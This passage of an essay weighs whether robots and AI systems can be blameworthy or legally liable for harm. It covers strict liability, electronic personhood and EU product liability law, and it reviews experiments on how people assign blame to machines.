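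Gogoshin acknowledges that robots can't feel guilt or receive forgiveness in the usual sense, and that blaming them might turn them into scapegoats. One reply uses Angela Smith's distinction between being blameworthy and being an appropriate target of active blame to argue that a robot could be the first without the second. A stranger may have no business criticising a man who behaves badly in his marriage, for instance, but his wife can blame him. If it is *never* appropriate for anyone to blame a robot, because of the kind of thing it is, the robot looks more like something exempt from responsibility. Gogoshin adds that robots, unlike people, don't need to feel the sting of disapproval in order to comply, since their designers can build compliance in. That sounds like managing robots rather than holding them to account, even though Gogoshin thinks people partly program one another too.

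List doesn't want to call machines responsible just because it would be convenient. If a hurricane does great damage and no human is responsible, he points out, it doesn't follow that the hurricane is. But he also denies that responsibility for a machine's acts must always fall on the people who made it. Parents greatly influence their children, yet we don't normally hold them responsible for what their adult children do. The comparison has limits, since a machine's makers, unlike parents, may sell thousands of copies and decide where they are used.

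List argues that society should allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings, such as medicine, transport and war, only if the systems themselves, or at least their legal representatives, are fit to be responsible for what the systems do. A system could qualify by meeting conditions like those for companies. Engineers could try to meet these conditions by writing moral rules into the system, which makes it easier to check in advance but requires them to state the rules precisely. Or they could train the system on thousands of examples of good decisions, which may capture human judgment better but is harder to verify. List also mentions Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka's proposal for an "ethical black box", which would record a robot's sensor data and internal states so that investigators could reconstruct what led to an accident.

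If the delivery robot met List's conditions, it would count as responsible under his rule. If it didn't, somebody else would take over its liability, perhaps with insurance to ensure that the plasterer was paid. Only some kinds of responsibility can be transferred this way, though List describes it as a full transfer. An insurance company can agree to pay for a crash you caused, but that doesn't make the company blameworthy for the crash. The transfer would therefore ensure compensation without holding the robot responsible, and if the robot did wrong and couldn't be accountable, Semler's gap would remain.

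### Liability without blame

Courts often require people to pay for harm without deciding that they are to blame. Under strict liability, which applies in parts of the food industry, a business may have to pay for an injury even if it took every reasonable precaution. List suggests a similar rule for the owners and operators of AI systems when the systems can't be responsible themselves. The plasterer wouldn't have to show that anyone at the firm was careless, and the firm would have a financial reason to make its robots safer. Kiener's strict answerability is less severe, because it requires people to explain themselves but lets them avoid blame and compensation payments by showing they took proper care.

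The law could also treat the robot like an employee. A reviewer whose comments appear in List's paper points out that an employer may be liable for what an employee does at work, and that negligence law judges conduct by an objective standard. A court could decide whether the robot's driving was unreasonable without asking whether the robot understood morality. If the driving was unreasonable, whoever used the robot for their own purposes could be liable.

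The law could also give duties to the robot itself. Fourie distinguishes *legal personhood*, the status of being able to hold legal rights and duties, from *legal agency*, the capacity to create rights and duties through one's own actions. A newborn baby is a legal person but can't sign a contract. A company can own property, make contracts and appear in court under its own name. Fourie argues that we can consider legal agency for an AI system without first deciding whether it is a moral agent. Fourie traces this separation of legal from moral agency to Kant, who distinguished conduct that accords with a duty from conduct motivated by it.

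According to List, a 2017 European Parliament report recommended exploring a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, which would be responsible for making good any damage they caused. The European Union has not adopted that idea. Its 2024 Product Liability Directive instead treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Someone injured by a defective product can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving that the manufacturer was careless. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made it easier to prove fault in cases involving AI. So if the plasterer's robot had duties and knowingly broke one, this branch of the law would treat its wrongdoing much as it treats a mechanical defect.

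A common objection to giving machines legal personhood is that it would hide human responsibility. The firm could register each robot as a separate legal person with fifty euros in its account. The plasterer would win his case against the robot, collect fifty euros and have no claim against anyone else. List would require a system to have enough money or insurance before it may operate. He says people shouldn't be able to escape the consequences of a harmful decision by saying "the algorithm did it".

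Insurance would cover the plasterer's wages, but people might still stop asking what the firm did. *Who's to Blame*, by Meier, Wylie and Laham, offers some evidence for this worry. It reports three studies, with 628 participants, about people and machines acting together in areas such as driving, medicine and war. Participants blamed whichever one had broken a norm, human or not. But in the third study, more blame for one went with less blame for the other. Even if Zimmerman is right that responsibility isn't a pie, people may divide blame as though it were. People can also make the opposite mistake. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026) cites Madeleine Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone", in which the nearest human operator gets too much of the blame for what an automated system did.

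### Do people blame machines?

Other experiments measure more directly how people judge machines. In the first study of *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), 50 people read a story involving an AI system and its human user and rated each one's part in the outcome. On average, they rated the AI's blame at 78.4 and the user's at 45. They also rated the AI higher than the user for causing the outcome (80.4 to 42.2) and for being able to foresee it.

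That study did not ask whether the AI had acted wrongly, but PsyPost's *New scientific findings highlight the complexity of moral judgments of AI agents* describes an experiment that measured both wrongness and blame, using dilemmas about a runaway trolley. Participants judged an action equally wrong whether a person or an AI had chosen it. They thought the AI deserved more blame than the person for diverting the trolley, but there was no such difference for pushing somebody off a footbridge. *Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) also studied both wrongness and blame. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) reports that participants in that study gave a robot some blame for choosing a fertiliser that polluted groundwater, but less than they gave a person or a company for the same choice.

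These results matter to the argument that calling an act wrong implies that its agent could be to blame. If most people said that a robot did wrong but refused to blame it, that would be some evidence that the ordinary concept of wrongness doesn't include blame. But in these experiments, people seem willing to make both judgments about machines. This fits the Simple View. It also fits the Complex View, since the participants may believe that machines have whatever else responsibility requires.

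In *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021) report two experiments, with 200 people each, about bail decisions in which the adviser or decision-maker was either a human or an AI system. Participants blamed the two about equally, but they gave the AI less forward-looking responsibility, which included the obligation to make sure that a defendant's rights were protected. This result is awkward for both the Simple View and the Complex View, because both hold that an agent can be to blame only if it can have duties, and the AI got about as much blame with less duty. It doesn't contradict either view, because participants didn't say that the AI had no duties, and the forward-looking ratings also covered its skills and authority.

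It is also hard to know what people mean when they say they blame a machine. Someone can blame the weather for a ruined picnic without thinking it owes her an apology. The participants who rated the AI high on blame also rated it high on causing the outcome, so some of them may have meant little more than that the AI was the cause. Asking whether they would resent the AI or accept an apology from it could help clarify what they meant.

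But even a perfect experiment would show only whom people tend to blame and what they mean by it. People once blamed their neighbours for ruining harvests by witchcraft. They sincerely meant that the neighbours deserved punishment, but they were wrong, because no one could ruin a harvest that way. People who blame the robot for the plasterer's injured wrist could be making a similar mistake about what it understands, and asking more people whether they blame it would not reveal the mistake.
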